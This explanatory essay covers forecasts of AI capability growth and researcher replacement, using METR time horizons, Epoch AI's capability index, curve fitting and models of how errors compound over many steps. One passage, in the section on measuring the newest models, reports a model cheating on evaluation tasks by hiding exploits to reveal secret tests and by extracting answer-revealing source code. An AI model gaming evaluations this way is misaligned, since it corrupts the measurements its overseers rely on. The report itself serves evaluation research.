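# Nonlinear AI progress and forecasting when machines will replace human researchers

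## What nonlinear progress means, and when AI helps or replaces researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work in research. They summarise papers, write and debug code, analyse data and, inside AI companies, help to build the next AI systems. Forecasts of how far this will go, and how soon, draw on computer science, economics and the history of earlier technologies. Many are about when machines will replace human researchers, which depends a good deal on what "replace" means and on how the pace of progress changes.

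A tool that lets researchers get more done seems to make them more valuable, but making the tool more useful also brings it closer to doing the whole job. Could AI raise the value of researchers for years and then quickly replace them?

Something like this happened to horses. According to The Scientist's *Horse sense*, railways took over long-distance transport in the nineteenth century but at first increased the use of horses, because people and freight still had to get to and from the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, retelling a comparison by the economist Wassily Leontief, reports that the American population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, before the internal combustion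 engine reversed the trend.

Economists disagree about how much the history of horse employment applies to people. *You are not a horse* objects that the analogy assumes what it needs to show. If AI becomes a perfect substitute for human labour, human work disappears more or less by definition, so the hard questions are how substitutable AI is now and what would have to change. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* makes the narrower claim that even if AI can substitute for people only in narrow tasks today, this does not rule out total replacement later. Both can be right, because the history of horses shows that partial substitution can be followed by total replacement, but not when to expect it.

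### Tasks and jobs

Researchers choose a problem, design a study, build the software or apparatus, run the experiment, analyse the results and explain them to others. An AI system can be very good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

AI is a complement to researchers when better AI raises the value of their work and the demand for it, and a substitute when better AI lowers that demand. AI that takes over a task people used to do is therefore not necessarily a substitute for researchers.

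Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects a year, and each takes ten days of a researcher's time, five of them for writing code. It needs 1,000 researcher-days a year. If an AI tool takes over the coding, the same 100 projects need only 500 researcher-days, and the laboratory could let half its staff go. But each project now costs about half as much, so some ideas that were too expensive to test become worth testing. If the laboratory runs 200 projects, it needs 1,000 researcher-days again. If it runs 250, it needs 1,250, a quarter more than before the tool arrived. In that case the tool is a substitute for researchers in coding but a complement to their job as a whole, because it increases the demand for their work.

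Programmers are in a similar position, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). In one test, programmers who used the coding assistant Copilot finished their software in about half the time. If the amount of programming to do were fixed, half as many programmers would be needed. Whether the number actually rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand for software, meaning how much more software people want when its price falls. The report also cites a well-known academic study that confidently predicted software would erode employment in accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. US employment in that category instead doubled, from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024. One occupation is weak evidence about another, though, and accounting software never came close to doing everything an accountant does.

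A job can also keep its title while the work changes. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the company's engineers directing and reviewing code instead of typing it themselves.

Economists also use "complements" and "substitutes" to describe pairs of tasks, which can cause confusion. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, asks whether coding and the rest of a researcher's work (thinking, writing, experiments, communication) are complements, like left and right shoes, or substitutes, like butter and margarine. If they are like shoes, extra code is of little use until somebody does more of the rest, so a tool that replaces people in coding can make their other work more valuable.

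### Shapes of growth

"Nonlinear" means only that a graph is not a straight line, which leaves a lot of room.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period and follows y = a + bt, where t is time. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time is constant, as in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

Superexponential growth is faster than exponential growth because the doubling time itself gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings then take 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the quantity would pass every finite value within five years. The hyperbola y = a + b/(t₀ − t), with b positive, also grows without limit as t approaches the date t₀. Real quantities do not become infinite, so a curve like this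 can describe growth only for a limited period, which may still be the period that matters.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as it nears a ceiling. Its early part looks exponential, which makes it hard to forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that when a logistic curve is fitted to only the early part, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

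A sudden jump is different from all of these. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. By this measure, chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. A smooth curve can be very steep without containing such a jump, as long as it continues the earlier trend.

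These labels mean little without a stated vertical axis. The exponential sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Two common measures of AI show how much the choice of axis matters.

One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI, and find the task length at which the AI's predicted success rate is 50% (or some other stated rate). A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, based on how long they take human experts. METR explains that the AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would.

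The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number, giving more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150.

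When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If models started at an ECI of 130 and gained 10 points every year, their scores would be 130, 140, 150 and 160, which form a straight line on a graph. If the same models' time horizon started at 15 minutes, it would grow to 1 hour, 4 hours and then 16 hours, which would look explosive on a graph.

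There may be no graph that shows the true shape of progress. Steps on the ECI scale are equal only because its statistical model makes an assumption about how scores rise with capability, and hours of human work are not units of ability either. A forecaster can still choose one axis and use it consistently. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curves. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth in hours, so a study that reports "linear" progress and one that reports "exponential" progress may be describing the same finding. An "exponential" fit on that scale means a double exponential in hours, in which the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

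### From time to jobs in three links

Forecasting when AI will replace human researchers involves three separate relationships that people often conflate: how AI capability changes over time, how capability translates into success on particular research tasks, and how success on those tasks changes the demand for researchers. Any one of these can be nonlinear while the other two are linear.

Suppose first that AI gains 5 points of capability one year, 10 the next and 20 the year after. If task success rises in proportion to capability, and demand for researchers falls in proportion to task success, then research jobs disappear faster each year, entirely because the capability gains are growing. To test this explanation, we would need to check whether measured capability has been rising faster over time.

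The second link can make success rates rise suddenly even when capability isn't accelerating. For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI plots a model's expected score against its ECI as a logistic curve. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the test to passing most of it. If capability rose by the same amount every year, the success rate on such a task might go from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%.

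Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works tolerably for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but badly for tasks it cannot yet do. A straight line through scores that are all close to zero may not reach the top for decades or even centuries. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering. He proposes instead to reason from how hard a task is in itself, using the human brain as a guide to the computing power and data it should need. This avoids extrapolating from near-zero scores, but the forecasts are still very uncertain because nobody knows how much searching it will take to find algorithms as good as the brain's.

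The horses illustrate the third link. If AI takes over another quarter of each project in the imaginary laboratory every two years, the first two links are exactly linear. As projects get cheaper, the laboratory runs more of them, until it reaches 250 projects and has no more ideas worth testing.

| Year | Share of each project done by AI | Researcher-days left per project | Projects a year | Researcher-days needed |
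|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 7.5 | 160 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 6 | 75% | 2.5 | 250 | 625 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 | 250 | 0 |

Demand for researchers rises by a quarter in four years and falls to zero by year 8, although the AI improves at a steady rate throughout. In year 4, the laboratory's hiring record would show AI as a complement to researchers, with no sign that demand was about to fall. The numbers are invented, and a different ceiling on projects would move the peak. The example also leaves out wages and any work that people insist on having a human do. Formal models of replacement address some of these limitations.

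The second link also does not guarantee the third, because succeeding at test tasks is different from succeeding at a job. According to METR, even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them against clear criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The time horizon is also based on how long the tasks take people with little background on them, who are closer to new hires than to experienced colleagues who know the project.

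### Uplift and the pace of progress

AI research forms a feedback loop, because the researchers whom AI helps or replaces are the people who improve AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three stages: a higher ECI gives more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort gives a higher ECI. He judges the strength of each stage separately.

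Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines it as how many times faster everyone at a company would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. People also use "uplift" for the number of extra staff who would be as useful as the AI, or for how much longer last week's work would have taken without it. These measures can give very different values.

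Speed and value are also different, and METR (2026) tries to separate them in a survey. Kwa mentions colleagues who use AI to build tools they would never have written by hand, such as one that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI saves a lot of time on such a tool, but research gains little from it. A large uplift also doesn't show whether AI is a complement to researchers or a substitute for them. In the laboratory above, the coding tool doubles what each researcher gets done whether the laboratory then hires people or dismisses them.

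The pace of progress is how fast AI capability rises relative to an earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures it using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Uplift is normally the larger of the two numbers, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that each input is only as useful as the other allows. Redwood Research estimates that the speed of research progress is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If labour becomes four times as effective and computing power stays the same, research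 goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and the rest to larger training runs, so AI as a whole would improve about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood considers quite different ones plausible.

### Which researchers

"Researcher" can mean a member of an AI company's technical staff or any scientist, and forecasts often concern only the first group. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, its term for the full automation of coding. The tasks used to measure the time horizon also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A date for the automation of coding is therefore a poor guide to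 when chemists will be out of work, since they spend much of their time on experiments that run at their own speed, with samples that a person or a robot has to handle.

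## Whether measured AI capability is accelerating

On most measures forecasters use, AI capability has risen faster since about 2024 than before. It is harder to say whether progress is still speeding up, has settled into a faster but steady pace, or got a temporary boost. Much of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon measure.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals attempting them. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours altogether. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people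 who succeeded, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate themselves.

Each AI then attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each AI, h and a steepness β. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For an AI with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms, the predicted success rate is 80% on 24-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks.

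A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes the model's estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

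Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the 2025 paper, the line showed the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trusted this slope more than the horizon of any single model, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would raise every model's horizon together and move the line up without changing its slope.

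*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis treating the times humans took on the tasks as uncertain rather than exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable: a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also change the trend's slope.

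### The trend and its revision

The first version of the trend ran from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, and the paper suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. A few months later, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

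In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

| Start of the trend | Original suite | Revised suite | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

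One reason the top row didn't change is that METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The other rows changed because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 (by 35% and 57%) and raised the estimate for GPT-5 (by 55%). So changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new suite is better but probably measures a slightly different trend.

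The later rows show faster growth, as expected if AI capability is accelerating. But an analyst could also get this pattern by choosing a start date after seeing the data, and the 2024 trend is based on few models.

The choice of axis also matters. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty barely increases between about 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential trend.

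Measured growth was faster on the part of the time-horizon scale where each doubling is harder, which suggests that differences in difficulty don't explain the acceleration. On METR's revised estimates, the frontier rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months. It then reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. Adjusting for difficulty would make the acceleration look larger, though this evidence is limited to two intervals between three models.

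### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
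| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The top of the last interval is more than twelve times the bottom. METR can locate the 50% crossing only with tasks that the model often fails, and the suite had few of those left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

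The choice of success rate also matters more than it used to, because the recent speed-up is smaller when AI has to be fairly reliable. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but the two doubled at almost the same pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 hours for 50% success but only 1 hour for 80%. He finds the model slightly above the recent trend at 50%, and on trend or slightly below it at 80%.

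Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) began measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. Counting these runs as successes overstates what the model can do, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly.

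In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure, and it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

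A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. The suites differ, so the comparison is rough, but these figures look more like fast, steady exponential growth than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI ran the most careful published test of whether progress has accelerated. It used four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each measure.

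A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data more closely than a straight line can, so a close fit proves little. Epoch AI therefore scored the curves on how well they predicted later data. For the time horizon, it fitted each curve only to data up to January 2024 and recorded the errors in its predictions for later AI models. It then added one more model to the fitted data and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the cutoff. In this method, called expanding-window cross-validation, each prediction uses only earlier data. Epoch AI also dropped observations to see whether a different curve would score best.

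Three of the four measures had sped up. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The two-line model also works only once someone has noticed a new kind of AI, so nobody could have used it in 2023 to predict the acceleration.

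WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. It might differ because the benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

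METR's November update reports that when models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that judgement lags behind coding, but they come from a single date and so can't show whether it is improving more slowly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a related gap between benchmarks and ordinary work, with far shorter time horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google.

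### The case for a plateau

In contrast, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) gives two arguments that METR's data fit a levelling-off curve at least as well as an exponential one.

The first is to fit a single S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading models. Growth on a sigmoid is steepest at the inflection point and slows afterwards. METR had found that the inflection point would lie far in the future, but this fit put it on 6 June 2025, already in the past. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

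That comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so missing the longest horizon by half an hour counts far more than any error on the horizons from 2019 to 2022, which were only seconds long. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that it tests the curves on the same data used to fit them.

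The second argument is more interesting because it offers a mechanism, in which an apparently exponential trend comes from successive technologies that each level off. It treats an AI's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning added to it, each following its own sigmoid. Base models improved quickly and then levelled off, with an inflection in November 2024. Reasoning then kept the horizon growing, and the fit put its inflection on 6 June 2026.

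The paper proves a general version for a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before any of them flattens, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each time one flattens, the growth rate drops by about one unit, and after the last one, growth stops unless there are new breakthroughs. With three technologies, each following a sigmoid, the rate would go from roughly 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.

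Models released since then show that the single sigmoid is wrong. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time put the frontier at roughly 100 minutes in June 2025, the curve's inflection point, so the curve implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, starts at 5.3 hours, which is above that ceiling.

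The two-technology model takes longer to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. In its 2025 paper, METR forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029. Counting back at one doubling every 207 days gives a little over four hours in mid-2026. By then both sigmoids in the model were at or past their halfway points, so each could at most double again, and the total could at most quadruple, to about 17 hours. A horizon of a working week is more than twice that. The working-week figure is second-hand and comes from a revised set of tasks, but METR's January revision changed no model's estimate by nearly enough to account for the difference.

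Like the plateau, the original exponential was too low. It predicted four hours for mid-2026, which is below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, a model released months earlier. The data since February 2026 therefore count against both the plateau and the seven-month doubling time.

Ge and colleagues could reply that something new has happened and that their model now needs a third sigmoid. They said from the start that a breakthrough would invalidate their forecast. But a model that can always add another sigmoid can fit any amount of growth after the fact. It usefully predicts only that growth will slow if the latest source of progress runs out and nothing replaces it, however steady the past trend looked.

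### A temporary jump

Reinforcement learning seems the source of progress most likely to run out. When AI companies began using it heavily to train reasoning models, it used a small share of their computing power, so they could scale it up many times over within a year or two. Once it uses a large share, they can scale it up only as fast as their total computing power grows. Horizons might then go back to doubling every seven months.

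Even a temporary speed-up would leave a lasting gain. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and growth then returned to the old rate, they would remain about 11 times longer than they would otherwise have been. A chart drawn during those two years would look the same as one showing permanent acceleration.

The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's two lines fit the idea that reasoning models changed the pace, but within a few months of each other, companies used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and users began using more computing power for each answer. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes. In August 2025 Greenblatt noted that scaling up reinforcement learning could have produced an eight-hour horizon by then, but had not. He saw somewhat faster progress without any very large jump. However, if a return to seven-month doublings began early in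 2026, it should have started to show by now, and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown.

A single large model can also produce a jump. On Anthropic's internal index, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make about six months of progress in two months. Todd considers four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, a general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains, and AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger, and a company cannot repeat an increase like that every few months. When Todd wrote, outside estimates also put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index.

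He proposed checking whether the next one or two major models also came in above the trend. After a jump alone, later models would follow a line parallel to the old one, only higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports progress on Anthropic's internal index at about twice the earlier rate. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the index and agrees, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits well. If so, part of the apparent doubling of the pace came from a single jump that need not recur.

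### Telling the curves apart

More data should eventually settle which curve is right, but probably not soon enough to be much use. The reason is visible in the equation for logistic growth. If y is the time horizon, K its ceiling and r its initial growth rate, then

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

On a logistic curve, y's proportional growth rate is still 99% of its initial value when y reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 90% when y reaches 10%. By that point, a doubling time that began at four months would have lengthened only to about four and a half. Both figures fall within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no sign of slowing. This is good evidence against a ceiling close to the level of today's models, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a ceiling ten times higher.

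Acceleration can also be hard to detect early. If the horizon doubles every four months, eight doublings take 32 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, eight doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9⁸)/0.1, or about 23 months. Eight doublings multiply the horizon by 256, which would turn a working week into about five working years, so the nine-month difference matters a good deal for planning. Yet the first three doublings would take 12 months at the steady rate and 10.8 months at the accelerating one, a difference that a single late model release could hide.

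Suppose today's horizon is 40 hours and three forecasters agree that it is doubling about every four months. The first expects a ceiling at 400 hours, the second expects steady exponential growth, and the third expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from now | Ceiling at 400 hours | Steady exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
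| 4 | 77 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 137 | 160 | 174 |
| 12 | 211 | 320 | 418 |
| 24 | 367 | 2,560 | about 16,600 |

After eight months the highest forecast is only 27% above the lowest. After a year it is twice the lowest, a gap well within METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that interval suggests, because errors in the tasks tend to shift all the models' results together, and several releases would provide more evidence than one. But by the time the forecasts are far apart, the time horizon is already hundreds or thousands of hours.

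Measuring how long people take on very long tasks would be expensive. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at one 400-hour task would take 1,600 hours of skilled work, nearly two thirds of the total human time spent on the original study of 170 tasks.

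## How steady gains in skill can produce sudden gains in task success

Even if AI improved at a steady pace, its success on a particular long task could go from rare to routine within a year or two. Long tasks have many steps, and the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of getting each step right.

### Compounding over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of each other, the AI completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which the AI succeeds half the time:

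n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | 50% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 98% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |

Raising success per step from 90% to 95% still leaves the chance of completing a 100-step task below 1%. Raising it from 98% to 99.5%, a much smaller gain, increases that chance from 13% to 61%. When errors are rare, the horizon n, the number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

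*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look as if it is stalling. When a model's accuracy on single questions rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, progress seems to be slowing, but the length of task the model can complete has doubled twice.

For any task with many steps, success rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate per step falls by a factor of about 22, or about four and a half halvings. If the error rate halves every four months, that takes about 18 months. The success rate on longer tasks rises in the same way, but later. Someone who tried the AI only at the start and end of this period would see a useless tool become a dependable one, even though the error rate fell at the same proportional pace throughout.

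### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal, countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time instead, and assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in each of them. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

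Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six AI agents. It matched them about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that the agents recovered badly from early mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%.

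In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, largely gave up the constant rate because of new work by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for people. With k below 1, an AI with a given 50% horizon would fail more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and less often on very long ones.

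Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such a curve cannot show what happens inside a task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, so the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would suggest. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant failure rate, the fit still gave a k of 0.53. Hamilton's curve may summarize success rates well, but it is weak evidence that an agent's failure rate falls as it works.

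### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that get repaired

The formula pⁿ assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI never recovers from one. Both assumptions are wrong for many systems, and they bias the formula's estimate in opposite directions.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out many steps in a row, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when the models answered without reasoning first, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant.

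To find out why, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models lost less accuracy over a long record that was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

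Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If each step succeeded or failed independently, their success rates per step would be about 99.99% and 99.95%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points, which hardly any ordinary benchmark could detect, would then account for a fivefold difference in the number of steps.

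Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of task length. Working with two open reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps in a task and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version in all four experiments. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read.

Error correction lets an AI complete longer tasks. Suppose an AI makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of its mistakes before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the 50% horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, rises from 69 steps to 693. If the AI learned to fix 95% of its mistakes, the horizon would double, even though it still made mistakes just as often.

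*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found signs of this in transcripts of failed runs. Newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which was more likely to repeat actions that had already failed. The newer models still struggled when feedback was unclear. An AI can fix only the mistakes it can detect. A failed test may expose a bug in seconds, but it may take months to discover that a research question was badly chosen. Horizons could therefore grow quickly in coding and slowly in research judgement, even if the AI made mistakes equally often in both.

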